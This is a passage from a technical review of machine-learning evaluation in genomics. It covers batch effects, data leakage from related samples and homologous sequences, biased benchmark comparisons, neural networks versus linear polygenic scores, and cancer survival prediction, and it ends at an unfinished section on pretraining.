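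The reply's main evidence was that, within each sequencing centre, classifiers trained on raw and adjusted counts were about equally accurate and relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that the adjustment did not add much information within a centre, but it can't rule out a tag that comes from differences between centres. It also doesn't show that the raw counts were valid, since they might themselves reflect human DNA. The team also found human sequence in only about 1 percent of the genomes in their databases, though that is still some 600 genomes in the larger one. When they repeated the analysis with newer tools and stricter filtering, they again found that cancer types had different microbes.

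They also scrambled the labels and the counts, and accuracy fell sharply. That drop does not rule out reliance on an artificial tag, because scrambling a finished dataset destroys the tag along with any real signal. The empty table was a better control because it removed the real signal and left the tag in place.

*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times, and it had played a key part in the founding of Micronoma, a company. According to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, Rob Knight, who led the original work, said the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true.

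More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these studies, which predicted survival and drug response, after they reanalysed their data with updated methods and could not reproduce the results. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

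Tumours may still contain microbes. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, published in 2026, concludes that many reported links in the same archive are probably false but that some are reliable. The paper's follow-up laboratory experiments found that one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*, made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread.

The best protection against batch effects is to spread the outcomes evenly across batches when planning the experiment. If every case came from one centre and every control from another, no later correction can separate the effect of the disease from that of the centre. With existing data, researchers can hold out whole centres and fit any correction on the training samples alone. In *Development and Validation of Gene Expression Based Diagnostic Classification*, Simon recommends a final test on samples from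 different clinical centres, processed at a different time from the training data, with cases and controls collected in the same way.

### Related samples on both sides of the split

Splitting samples randomly into training and test sets assumes that they are independent. In biology they often aren't, because many cells come from the same donor, people share ancestors, and some stretches of DNA are copies of others. The research company Arcadia Science (2025) argues that this is a general problem for large biological models, since evolution makes their training examples dependent.

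In the simplest case, a single-cell study has 1,000 cells from each of 20 donors, 10 of them ill, and the researchers put a random 80 percent of the cells in the training set, including about 800 from each donor. A model that has learned only to recognise the donors will classify every held-out cell correctly, but will do no better than chance on cells from a new donor. Flexible models are especially good at recognising donors because a donor's cells may share a complicated pattern across many genes. The solution is to hold out whole donors, which makes the number of donors the sample size.

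Relatives cause a similar problem in trait studies. Siblings share long stretches of DNA and often a childhood home, so a model can predict a person's height partly by recognising the family. This is one reason to remove close relatives, as Wainschtein and colleagues did, or at least to keep each family on one side of the split. If cases and controls come from different populations, more distant ancestry can also mislead, because the model may learn to tell the populations apart. Whether relatedness counts as leakage depends on the model's purpose. A geneticist who wants to predict disease in strangers should not test on the training participants' cousins. But if a maize breeder wants to predict new plants from the same cross, plants from that cross are the right test set.

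DNA sequences can also be related. Over evolutionary time, genomes have duplicated genes and many other stretches, and sequences that descend from a common ancestor are called homologous. Researchers often hold out whole chromosomes for testing, which keeps neighbouring stretches together but can still leave one copy of a duplicated sequence in the training set and another, on a different chromosome, in the test set.

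In *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models*, Rafi and colleagues studied models that predict human gene expression from DNA and found that accuracy on a test sequence varied with its similarity to the training sequences. Similar sequences tend to have similar activity, so even a completely overfitted model that has learned nothing about gene regulation can do well on test sequences that resemble its training data. The team's tool, hashFrag, uses the standard search program BLAST to compare the sequences and score each match. It can then remove test sequences that resemble training ones, report accuracy separately by degree of similarity, or create a new split with as little similarity as possible between the training and test sets. The team also found that training on the improved splits can make models more accurate.

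*Refnd* (2026) measures the inflation, though on peptides (short protein fragments) rather than DNA. With a random split, predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.599 for a linear model and 0.664 for a small neural network. When the researchers controlled the leakage, both fell to roughly 0.51, and the network's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.022. About two thirds of its apparent advantage had therefore depended on similar peptides being in both the training and test sets. The lead shrank less, to 0.050, in a different check that kept the random split but counted only test peptides at most 50 percent identical to their nearest training peptide. The correlations there were 0.448 and 0.498. Both checks show that the random split greatly overstated the accuracy of both models.

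A model can also do poorly once its training and test sets no longer share homologous sequences. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) describes GLM-Prior, a model that predicts which transcription factors regulate which genes. On yeast genes split this way with hashFrag, it scored 0.03 on a measure of how well it ranked true links above false ones, compared with 0.01 by chance.

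Researchers have no agreed definition of "too similar". For a model of yeast DNA, *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* removed any training sequence that matched a validation or test sequence over at least 5 percent of its length with at least 30 percent identity. *mRNABench*, a set of tests for models of messenger RNA, offers a split that keeps all genes with a known common origin on the same side. If gene A is related to B, and B to C, all three stay together.

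*Rethinking Genomic Modeling Through Optical Character Recognition* (2026) uses a much weaker check, counting only test sequences that appear in full in the training data. By that standard, just 12 of 4,297 sequences in one benchmark had leaked, but a copy of a gene with a single changed letter would count as new. The paper defends the rule by noting, correctly, that unrelated stretches of DNA often share short motifs. hashFrag deals with this by ignoring matches that score below a cut-off, which its developers set by looking at the match scores of randomly shuffled sequences, according to its tutorial.

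Foundation models add another problem, because their pretraining data may include the test data. scGPT, for example, was pretrained on more than 33 million cells, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) warns that later tests may use overlapping collections. Pretraining doesn't normally include the outcomes, so the leak is less direct than a labelled copy in the training set, but it could still give a pretrained model an advantage over a regression fitted without those cells. The cleanest solution is to separate the test data before pretraining, which takes a lot of computing. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* describes splits of protein sequences with no detectable homology between them, used for both pretraining and the final test.

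### Unequal tuning and overused benchmarks

A comparison can be unfair even if no test samples leak into training. Developers of a new network may try hundreds of combinations of layers, learning rates and stopping times, but run ridge regression once with the default penalty. The best penalty depends heavily on the number of samples, so the default may be badly wrong. A fair comparison gives each method the same inputs and a similar amount of tuning on the same validation data. If only the network receives a patient's age, its lead may come from age and not from its architecture.

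Data preparation can matter more than the type of model. Ambroise and McLachlan got very similar results from two classifiers when they selected genes the same way, and concluded that the selection method and the number of genes mattered more than the classifier. Researchers who change both the data preparation and the model at once can easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

Trying many methods and reporting only the best result also overstates accuracy. If ten classifiers guess independently at random on 50 held-out patients, the best will typically be right about 61 percent of the time. With 5,000 patients, it would be right about 51 percent of the time. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes an experiment that applied ten common methods, including neural networks, random forests and penalised regression, to real microarray data. It distinguishes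 the bias caused by choosing the best settings from the bias caused by then choosing the best method, and calls the effect of the second "drastic".

Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting one cross-validation inside another. The inner one uses only the training folds to choose the genes, settings and type of model. The outer one then tests the chosen model on a fold that was not used to choose it. This takes more computing time, which is an obstacle for large networks but hardly matters for a penalised regression on 100 patients.

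The same selection can happen across a whole field, and no single team can fully prevent it. When many groups test their methods on one public dataset and publish the successes, the best published score will be partly luck, even if every group cross-validates correctly. The colon dataset, for example, has 62 samples, so classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Six of the samples may also be mislabelled. If all six are, a perfect classifier would appear to have an error of about 10 percent, yet one group reported an error of 2 percent using three genes. Public contests such as the Virtual Cell Challenge can provide the best remedy, which is fresh test data whose outcomes the organisers keep hidden.

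Even a large benchmark can overstate a model's accuracy if it mixes easy and hard comparisons. In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) examined large models that predict which genetic variants cause disease. They found that the models' measured accuracy was inflated because harmful variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 variants in protein-coding DNA, 800 of them harmful, and 1,000 elsewhere, 50 of them harmful. A model that gave every coding variant the same high score and every other variant the same low score would have an AUC of 0.88 overall, but only 0.5 within each group, because it couldn't distinguish harmful variants from harmless ones in the same group. Lu and colleagues therefore compare models separately for each type of variant.

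## Do neural networks predict traits from genotypes better than linear scores?

Neural networks have tended to predict human traits slightly worse than the best linear scores, even though they can represent epistasis, which polygenic scores can't. Type 1 diabetes is the best-supported exception. In crops and livestock, neither approach consistently predicts better.

### A test on 28 human traits

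Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, used data from UK Biobank on 125,000 people of European ancestry for each trait, with about 1.2 million variants. They trained on 75,000 people, used 25,000 to choose between a larger and a smaller network, and held out the other 25,000. For each of 28 traits they compared three models:

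- A linear score from the PGS Catalogue, a public collection of published scores. Its weights came from at least 50,000 people outside UK Biobank, and from an LD-aware method, which allows for the correlation between variants when it estimates their effects.
- A nonlinear network with three fully connected hidden layers.
- A linear network with the same layers and the same number of weights, but without the nonlinear function after each unit. Stacked sums reduce to one weighted sum, so this network can represent only additive effects.

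The difference in performance between the nonlinear and linear networks is an estimate of how much the nonlinearity adds. The nonlinear networks' squared correlation with the trait (r²) was a median of 6.9 percent higher than that of the linear networks, but only 93.2 percent of that of the linear scores. These figures are relative, so if a linear network explained 10 percent of the variance in a trait, a typical nonlinear one would explain about 10.7 percent.

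Across five heart and metabolic traits, the nonlinear network ranged from 14.6 percent worse than the linear one for fasting glucose to 35 percent better for blood clots in the veins. On average, it was 7.8 percent better than the linear network but 37 percent less accurate than the published scores. With as many as 198 non-genetic features added, the nonlinear networks still beat the linear ones, by a median of 3.8 percent, but reached only 94.9 percent of the r² of an ordinary regression on the score and the same features.

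The networks had the same published weights as the linear scores, so the scores did not have an unfair advantage just because those weights came from other, sometimes larger, datasets. Kelemen and colleagues multiplied each person's allele count (the 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant) by the published weight before passing it to the network, so a network only had to add up its inputs to reproduce the score. The linear networks could have done this exactly, but after training they predicted less well than the score they started from. With 1.2 million variants, the first layer of the larger network has up to 119 million weights, too many to estimate well from 75,000 people. The networks predicted less well mainly because of the resulting variance, as the theory of overfitting would predict.

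Of the 28 traits, 21 were cancers, which depend partly on mutations that people acquire during life, so the selection was not typical. The study also provides no evidence about people of other ancestries.

### How can an additive trait look epistatic?

Even the 6.9 percent may overstate the contribution of epistasis. Linkage disequilibrium can make a purely additive trait look epistatic when the variant that affects it is missing from the data. Kelemen and colleagues call this joint tagging. Here is a simple case:

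1. A study measures variants 1 and 2, which lie near each other. A quarter of chromosomes carry both, a quarter only variant 1, a quarter only variant 2, and a quarter neither. The two variants are therefore uncorrelated.
2. Variant 3 lies between them, and the study doesn't measure it. It occurs on every chromosome that carries both 1 and 2, and on no others.
3. Each copy of variant 3 raises the trait by one unit. Variants 1 and 2 do nothing.
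4. In the measured data, the trait is higher only when variants 1 and 2 occur together on a chromosome, so they appear to interact.

If each person had just one such chromosome, an additive model of variants 1 and 2 would capture two thirds of the genetic variance. Adding an interaction term would capture all of it, but so would a single weight on variant 3. Variants 1 and 2 are uncorrelated here, so a low correlation between two variants doesn't rule out that they jointly tag a third. Kelemen and colleagues cite an earlier study of gene expression that reported many epistatic effects, which later turned out to be false positives of this kind.

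A neural network that exploits joint tagging may predict better, which is fine if prediction is the only aim. But a linear method could achieve the same gain with denser genotyping, so the gain is not evidence that a trait needs a nonlinear model.

To measure the effect, Kelemen and colleagues simulated traits using real genotypes at 500,000 variants. Each trait had 2,000 causal variants, whose effects were additive, epistatic (in groups of four), or a mixture. To create joint tagging, they deleted up to half of the causal variants that had at least two correlated neighbours. They also tried two corrections. One multiplied the allele counts by LD-aware weights, as in the analysis of real traits. The other kept only variants at least 500,000 base pairs apart. The table gives the nonlinear network's average advantage over the linear one, as a percentage of the r² of an additive score.

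| Simulated trait | Correction | Advantage of nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all causal variants measured | None | 3.7% |
| Additive, some causal variants deleted | None | 1.6% |
| Additive, some causal variants deleted | LD-aware weights | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Additive, some causal variants deleted | Distant variants only | −1.2% |
| One third epistatic | LD-aware weights | 2.8% |
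| Two thirds epistatic | LD-aware weights | 9.4% |
| Entirely epistatic | None | 10.9% |
| Entirely epistatic | LD-aware weights | 9.5% |

Surprisingly, the nonlinear network in the first row predicted better than the linear one on a trait with no epistasis and no missing variants. Kelemen and colleagues think it used correlated neighbouring variants to estimate the additive effects more accurately.

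The LD-aware weights removed almost all of the false advantage and kept most of the real one. They are meant to give both networks, from the start, much of what a network could learn from joint tagging. But the correction can't be complete. In the example with three variants, no weights for variants 1 and 2 let an additive model explain more than two thirds of the variance, and Kelemen and colleagues accept that some of the artefact remains. They also didn't test the weights on additive traits with every causal variant measured, where the false advantage was largest. So the 6.9 percent on real traits is better read as a rough upper limit on what these networks gained from epistasis than as an estimate. Requiring variants to be far apart is cruder and discards most of the signal, so it is no use for building a score.

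### Why do additive models capture most interactions?

A linear network came within about 10 percent of a nonlinear one even when the simulated trait consisted entirely of four-way interactions. The reason, according to *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008), is that genes can interact strongly inside cells while most of the resulting differences between people remain additive. *Open problems in human trait genetics* calls the interactions inside cells biological epistasis and the additivity between people a lack of statistical epistasis.

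In a simplified version of their argument, a trait equals 1 in people who have a particular allele (version of the DNA) at each of two independent sites, and 0 in everyone else. To keep the arithmetic short, each person has one copy of each site, and the allele has frequency p at both. A share p² of people have both alleles, so the trait's total variance is p²(1 − p²). Having the allele at the first site raises the expected value of the trait by p, because it matters only in people who also have the allele at the second. The best additive model therefore gives each site a weight of p, and its predictions have a variance of 2p³(1 − p). Dividing this by the total variance gives an additive share of 2p/(1 + p).

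| Allele frequency (p) | Total variance | Additive variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 18% |

When the allele is common, almost everyone has it at the other site, so its effect is nearly the same in everyone. When it is rare, the interaction accounts for most of the variance, but that variance is very small because only 1 percent of people have both alleles. If a trait depended on three such pairs of sites, one at each frequency, an additive model would still capture 78 percent of the genetic variance.

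(The 67 percent in the middle row is the same two thirds as in the joint tagging example, because the arithmetic is identical. Data on the two measured sites alone can't show whether they interact or jointly tag a third.)

Hill and colleagues worked with two copies of each site and averaged over realistic allele frequencies, which means that one allele is rare at most sites. The additive share was 76 percent for a trait that needs both alleles. They also took three extreme cases of epistasis from published crosses between animal or plant lines. In these cases, the additive share rose from between 0 and 11 percent at a frequency of 0.5, which is typical of such crosses, to between 42 and 85 percent at the frequencies expected in a natural population.

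The argument doesn't hold for every possible trait. If any one of 100 genes were enough to produce the trait, the additive share would be close to zero. But relatives would then hardly resemble each other, and real relatives do. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, Hill and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. This is the two-to-one ratio expected from additive effects, since fraternal twins share half of their additive variation. Epistasis would raise the ratio and a shared home would lower it, so the two could cancel out, but they are unlikely to do so this closely across so many traits.

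Some statistical epistasis exists. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* tested 53 traits in 291,273 UK Biobank participants to see whether variants already associated with a trait also interacted with the rest of the genome as a whole. Of 21 significant results, 16 remained after the researchers removed the additive effects of nearby variants, which is few for so large a study. A network would also have to estimate each interaction from limited data, and by the Daetwyler formula such estimates are inaccurate when the effects are many and small.

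### Type 1 diabetes

The strongest evidence for neural networks on human genotypes comes from Sigurdsson, Louloudis and colleagues (2023), in *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics*. Their network, genome-local-net (GLN), has a first layer that processes variants in neighbouring pairs. Each pair has its own weights, unlike in a convolutional network, but GLN has far fewer weights than a fully connected network. They used UK Biobank data from about 414,000 people for training and validation, and from about 46,000 others for testing.

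For type 1 diabetes, GLN's AUC was 0.04 higher than that of a lasso Sigurdsson and colleagues had written themselves. On the other seven diseases, the difference was at most 0.01. Because a team promoting a network may not write the best available lasso, they also ran two established packages for penalised regression, bigstatsr and snpnet. These outperformed GLN on six of the eight diseases, by an average of only 0.006 and 0.008. GLN still did better on type 1 diabetes, which makes that result much more convincing.

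The result is also biologically plausible. The largest genetic risks for type 1 diabetes lie in the HLA region of chromosome 6, which contains many immune genes, and earlier studies had already found interactions there. A follow-up analysis examined the variants GLN relied on most and found an interaction between one near the gene HLA-DQB1 and one at the insulin gene on chromosome 11. Joint tagging is an unlikely explanation for that pair, because variants on different chromosomes are normally inherited independently. It could still explain interactions within chromosome 6. It doesn't require the variants to be correlated with each other, so the low correlation that Sigurdsson and colleagues report between many of them doesn't rule it out.

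Part of the gain may not require a network. GLN received each genotype in one-hot form, with a separate input for zero, one and two copies of a variant, so the effect of one copy didn't have to be halfway between the effects of none and two. This kind of departure from additivity at a single site is called dominance, and five of GLN's 20 most important variants for type 1 diabetes showed it. The two packages fitted additive models, which can't represent dominance. The team's own lasso used one-hot inputs and still fell short after further tuning, but no comparison combined one-hot inputs with an established package.

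In *Deep learning for polygenic prediction*, Grealey, Abraham and colleagues simulated 60 traits in up to 100,000 people, with non-additive effects accounting for 0 to 80 percent of the heritability. In one group of traits, some pairs of variants had an extra effect only in people with exactly one copy of each. With 100,000 people, the R² of a neural network using one-hot inputs was 25 percent higher on these traits than that of an elastic net using ordinary allele counts. When the elastic net also received one-hot inputs, it outperformed the network.

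The elastic net was the best method overall, but the network gained more from extra data. When the total sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000 people (60 percent of them for training), the network's average R² rose from 0.15 to 0.32, an increase of 113 percent, compared with less than 56 percent for the other methods. Grealey and colleagues suggest that networks might perform as well with a million people or more. But their simulations fairly strongly favored networks, because the interactions involved only 250 pairs of variants, all on one chromosome, and real epistasis may be spread much more thinly.

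Sigurdsson and colleagues also compared GLN with their lasso on 338 diseases and traits. GLN was better overall, with clear gains for several autoimmune diseases. For rheumatoid arthritis, it had an AUC of 0.664, against 0.624 for the lasso. But this larger comparison left out the established packages, and its lasso may have been weak. For 236 of the 338, the best model used only age, sex and ten measures of ancestry, with no variants. For rheumatoid arthritis, a network using only these reached 0.634, higher than the lasso with the variants added. A lasso can drop variants, so one with a well-chosen penalty should rarely do much worse than a model without them. Sigurdsson and colleagues used just two preset penalties, depending on the number of cases.

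### Combining a score with age and sex

Networks have a clearer advantage when the variants have already been reduced to a single score. Hui, Dudek and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors affecting polygenic score performance across diverse cohorts*, predicted body mass index (BMI) in four large cohorts, separately for people of European and African ancestry. Their basic network had only eight inputs: age, sex, five measures of ancestry and a polygenic score for BMI. They compared it with a lasso that had the same inputs plus two products, score × age and score × sex, which let the score's effect vary with age and sex.

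The network's cross-validated R² was on average 23 percent, and at most 67 percent, higher than the lasso's. When both models also received all the other features, such as exercise and cholesterol, the average difference fell to 9.5 percent. Overfitting is a minor problem here, since even the smallest group had 1,789 people, or more than 200 for each of the eight features.

Still, a better linear model might have closed much of the gap. The lasso, as Hui and colleagues describe it, had only a straight-line term for age, so it couldn't represent the tendency of BMI to rise until late middle age and then fall. A network can learn that curve. The network's lead was smaller in UK Biobank, and Hui and colleagues suggest that the narrower age range there, 39 to 73, may be the reason. That would fit if the lead came largely from the curve. Interactions with the score probably explain little of it,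 since adding the two products to the lasso raised its R² by only 3.9 percent on average. A regression with a squared term for age would be a simple way to check how much of the lead comes from the curve.

The result is compatible with that of Kelemen and colleagues, whose networks also received non-genetic features but did worse than linear models. Those networks had to handle hundreds of thousands of variants at once. The result also doesn't show that a network can find epistasis, because Hui and colleagues' network received the variants only as a precomputed additive sum. They also included interactions with age in a linear score, by estimating how each variant's effect changes with age and using those estimates alongside the usual ones. This increased the score's R² from 0.0715 to 0.0771.

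### Crops and livestock

GBLUP, the standard method in breeding, models only additive genetic effects. This suits breeders choosing parents, who want to know each candidate's breeding value, the sum of its additive effects, because parents pass on single alleles and sexual reproduction breaks up favourable combinations of them. A model that predicts the plants' own yields more accurately may therefore still rank them worse as parents.

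Kusmec, Negus and Yu (2025), in *Critical evaluation of the theory and practice of feed-forward neural networks*, argue that this makes many comparisons with GBLUP misleading. If a network predicts yield better than GBLUP, the reason may simply be that non-additive effects influence yield and GBLUP leaves them out. To find out whether the network itself is better, one should compare it with a classical method that can represent the same effects. They recommend kernel regression, which generalises GBLUP. It predicts a plant's trait as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training plants, with weights

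α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

Here y contains the training plants' trait values, K contains their pairwise similarities, λ is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. If the similarity between two plants is the sum of the products of their allele counts, the result is GBLUP. If similarity instead falls with genetic distance along a bell curve, the model also captures epistasis. The model has one weight for each training plant, however many variants there are.

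Kusmec and colleagues compared kernel regression with fully connected networks for predicting maize yields in many environments, using data on DNA, soil, weather and farm management. The networks persistently failed to outperform kernel regression, though the researchers note that they tried only a small part of the range of possible networks.

Neural networks do about as well as plain GBLUP. Montesinos-López, Montesinos-López and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets genomic selection*, tested both on 14 plant datasets with 318 to 1,403 lines each. They tuned the network thoroughly, using 250 rounds of optimisation and an inner cross-validation that excluded the test plants. Neither method consistently predicted better. The table shows some of the correlations between predicted and observed traits.

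| Trait | Lines | Network | GBLUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to heading (EYT_2 dataset) | 775 | 0.523 | 0.479 |
| Days to heading (EYT_1 dataset) | 776 | 0.554 | 0.523 |
| Grain yield (EYT_1 dataset) | 776 | 0.479 | 0.481 |
| Spot blotch, a fungal disease | 438 | 0.244 | 0.260 |
| *Septoria nodorum*, a fungal disease | 438 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

With 438 lines, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.05. The difference between the two methods is less uncertain because both predicted the same lines, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are still weak evidence. The neural network's leads for days to heading look more substantial. However, GBLUP was the only method it was compared with, so these leads may reflect non-additive effects that kernel regression might also capture.

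Papers that introduce a new network often report much larger gains. In *ResGene-T*, Pathak, Ahuja and de Sturler (2026) arrange a plant's variants into a stack of small images and pass them to a network designed for photographs. The network's average correlation on ten traits in soybean, rice and sorghum was 0.428. The best method from outside the team, a linear support vector machine, reached 0.374, and a ridge regression equivalent to GBLUP reached 0.323. The paper reports gains of 14.5 to 41.5 percent over seven existing methods.

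There is good reason to doubt that these gains would hold up. The datasets have only 269 to 451 varieties. For each trait, Pathak and colleagues tried 16 configurations of their network and reported the one that predicted best, and they describe no separate validation data for making this choice. If 16 equally good configurations had independent errors of 0.05 in their correlations, the best correlation would be about 0.09 too high. The true inflation should be smaller, because the configurations were tested on the same plants, but the lead over the support vector machine, which ran with a single preset configuration, is only 0.054. The rival networks were each tried in eight configurations, so selection is less likely to explain the whole lead over them.

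The linear baseline also looks weak. The support vector machine is linear too, and without any tuning it beat the ridge regression by 0.051. One possible cause is that the paper codes missing genotypes as −1, which a linear model would treat as fewer than zero copies of an allele. The network's design is also questionable. Kusmec and colleagues note that a list of variants doesn't meet the assumption behind convolutional filters.

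The reported gains from earlier networks also call for caution. Pathak and colleagues write in their review that the network DNNGP consistently beat GBLUP and other methods in the 2023 paper that introduced it, but in their own comparison it came last of nine, behind the ridge regression. *Genomic Selection Integrated with High-Throughput Phenotyping and Speed Breeding*, a 2026 review of rice breeding, describes a similar problem with another network, which beat both GBLUP and kernel regression on maize and eucalyptus. That comparison relied on random splits and extensive tuning, so it may not predict how the network would do on unrelated families or later generations.

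Results in livestock are mixed too, and networks tend to show larger gains on simulated data than on real data. *From linear models to deep learning* lists a 2020 comparison in which a convolutional network's prediction error was more than 25 percent lower than that of GBLUP and the lasso on simulated data, but only about 3 percent lower on real pig data. *ReaGP* (2026) introduced a network that beat six other methods on most traits in two plant datasets, but on only a few traits in three datasets from pigs and cattle.

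Some livestock traits have very little non-additive genetic variation for a neural network to detect. *Genomic prediction of feed efficiency in boars by deep learning* estimated that additive effects accounted for about 24 and 26 percent of the variance in feed efficiency in two pig populations. Dominance added at most 2.2 percentage points, and the estimate for epistasis was zero in one population and small in the other.

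## Which methods win on a few hundred patients, and does pretraining change that?

Most methods predict cancer survival no better than a Cox model that uses only a few clinical variables, such as age and tumour stage, even when they also use tens of thousands of molecular measurements. For classifying tumours, penalised regression and random forests were long hard to beat, but neural networks pretrained on artificial tables now do somewhat better. Pretraining on real, unlabelled gene expression data has helped much less.

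### Classifying patients by gene expression

*Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction* (Smith, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest early comparison. It covers 24 classification tasks and 26 survival tasks, with datasets of 20 to 1,134 samples. Most of the classification tasks were to distinguish early from advanced tumours or low-grade from high-grade ones. Only one task concerned response to treatment, and it used 69 samples from people with ulcerative colitis.

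They compared three classifiers using nested cross-validation. Ridge-penalised logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A random forest averages many decision trees, each built on a random selection of the patients, which it splits by one gene at a time. K-nearest neighbours gives a patient the most common label among the k most similar training patients.

The random forest did best on 13 tasks, logistic regression on nine and nearest neighbours on two. But logistic regression was more consistent and had the best average, so Smith and colleagues recommend it, with all of the roughly 58,000 genes as input. Limiting the models to about 1,500 transcription factors, in the hope of reducing overfitting, made no difference to classification and made survival predictions worse.

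Smith and colleagues also tested an early form of pretraining. They condensed the genes in about 37,000 samples into 512 features, without using any labels. They did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and with two kinds of autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each sample and reconstruct it. They then trained the same classifiers on these features. Accuracy fell with all three methods, even though the 37,000 samples included most of the tumours used in the classification tasks.

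This is probably because such methods keep whatever varies most. A gene that differs slightly but consistently between early and advanced tumours could be an excellent predictor, but the compression may discard it because its variation is tiny next to the differences between tissues. Using some of the labels while training the autoencoder helped slightly with new patients from the same studies, but not with patients from other studies.

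### Survival and the clinical baseline

*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) tested survival prediction on 18 cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The datasets had a median of 249 patients and 62 deaths. Each patient had between 5 and 11 clinical variables and more than 90,000 molecular ones, covering gene expression, short regulatory RNAs, mutations and copy number (how many copies of a stretch of DNA the tumour has). Researchers call such combinations of molecular data multi-omics data.

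The table gives average results for some of the methods. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the actual outcome, averaged over time, so lower is better.

| Method | Concordance index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Block forest | 0.620 | 0.174 |
| Cox model, clinical variables only | 0.618 | 0.175 |
| CoxBoost, clinical variables unpenalised | 0.618 | 0.174 |
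| Random forest | 0.562 | 0.179 |
| CoxBoost | 0.552 | 0.175 |
| Lasso | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| No features (same prediction for everyone) | 0.500 | 0.180 |

Adding the molecular features made most methods worse than the clinical model. The lasso selected 16 features on average, and typically none of them were clinical. It applies the same penalty to every feature, and with so many molecular ones, some will look more predictive than age or stage by chance. With 250 patients and 90,000 independent noise features, the strongest would typically have a correlation of about 0.28 with the outcome.

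CoxBoost, which builds a Cox model in small steps, had the same problem. When Herrmann and colleagues exempted the clinical variables (eight on average) from the penalty, its concordance rose from 0.552 to 0.618, which only brought it level with a model that used no molecular data.

Block forest was the only method with a higher concordance than the clinical model. It is a random forest that draws candidate features separately from each type of data, so the molecular features can't crowd out the clinical ones. Its lead of 0.002 was not statistically significant (p = 0.86), and some of the team had helped develop it.

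### Do newer methods predict survival better?

Herrmann and colleagues didn't test neural networks, but *SurvBoard* (Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten deep learning methods with block forest and priority-lasso on 28 cancer datasets from four research programmes. Priority-lasso is a penalised Cox method that fits one type of data at a time, each adding to the prediction from the earlier ones. The two classical methods did best overall, using clinical variables and gene expression. Adding further types of molecular data made most methods less accurate.

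The ranking depended on the measure, however. The network MultimodalSurvivalPrediction had the best average rank for concordance, though several other methods came close, but it was among the worst for the Brier score and for calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and actual survival rates. A model can put patients in the right order and still greatly overestimate everyone's risk, which matters if a doctor uses the prediction to choose a treatment. Conversely, on a large breast cancer dataset, priority-lasso had the best Brier score and calibration but one of the worst concordances.

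More data helped the networks most. Among models that used gene expression alone, the networks came somewhat closer to the classical methods on datasets with more deaths. Wissel and colleagues also trained models on many cancer types at once. All the networks trained this way improved significantly on two of the three measures, while block forest improved least. This suggests that networks do worse on patient cohorts largely because the cohorts have too few samples.

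Tests on separate cohorts produced no clear winner. Among models trained on Canadian pancreatic cancer patients, block forest made the best predictions for a different group. For liver cancer, two of the deep methods did well on both concordance and the Brier score. Priority-lasso matched their concordance but had one of the worst Brier scores.

In *Cancer multi-omics joint dimension reduction leads to reliable and interpretable survival predictions*, Le Goff, Guillemot and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on the 18 cancers that Herrmann and colleagues had used. The methods condense several types of molecular data into a few features, which a ridge-penalised Cox model then combines with the clinical variables. They generally matched the clinical model on concordance, and some had significantly better Brier scores. Running PCA on each type of data separately worked about as well as the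 specialised methods. Le Goff and colleagues did not test any deep networks.

They also report improvements of more than 10 percent over the clinical model in 7 of the 18 cancers. But for each cancer they picked the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, so some of the improvement is probably luck. The leukaemia dataset, where the best concordance was 21 to 28 percent higher, has only 35 patients, 14 of whom died.

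### Why do the simpler methods do well, and where do they fail?

Gene expression is highly redundant. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on eight cancer classification tasks with 12,000 to 20,500 genes. The average AUC was 0.953 with all genes and 0.945 with 500 random genes. So a weighted sum of almost any large set of genes captures most of the signal. Ridge regression suits such data because it spreads weight across correlated genes, which partly cancels out their measurement errors. A more flexible model can also fit interactions and thresholds, but it has to estimate them from the same few patients.

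A random forest can represent both, and it limits overfitting by averaging trees that each fit different noise. A Cox model suits small cohorts because it uses data from surviving patients and can estimate its weights without knowing how the baseline risk changes over time.

A standard Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times, so it can't represent a feature that matters only in the first year.

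Random forests perform poorly when only a few of many features matter. A standard forest chooses each split from a random subset of features, usually about the square root of the total number. If five of 200 features are informative, the subset has about a 30 percent chance of including at least one of them. With five of 30,000, the chance is about 3 percent. López-García and colleagues simulated tables with three, five or seven informative features and measured how often a forest gave an informative feature a higher importance than an irrelevant one. The rate fell from 73 percent with 200 features to 53 percent with 30,000, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

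### Pretraining on millions of cells

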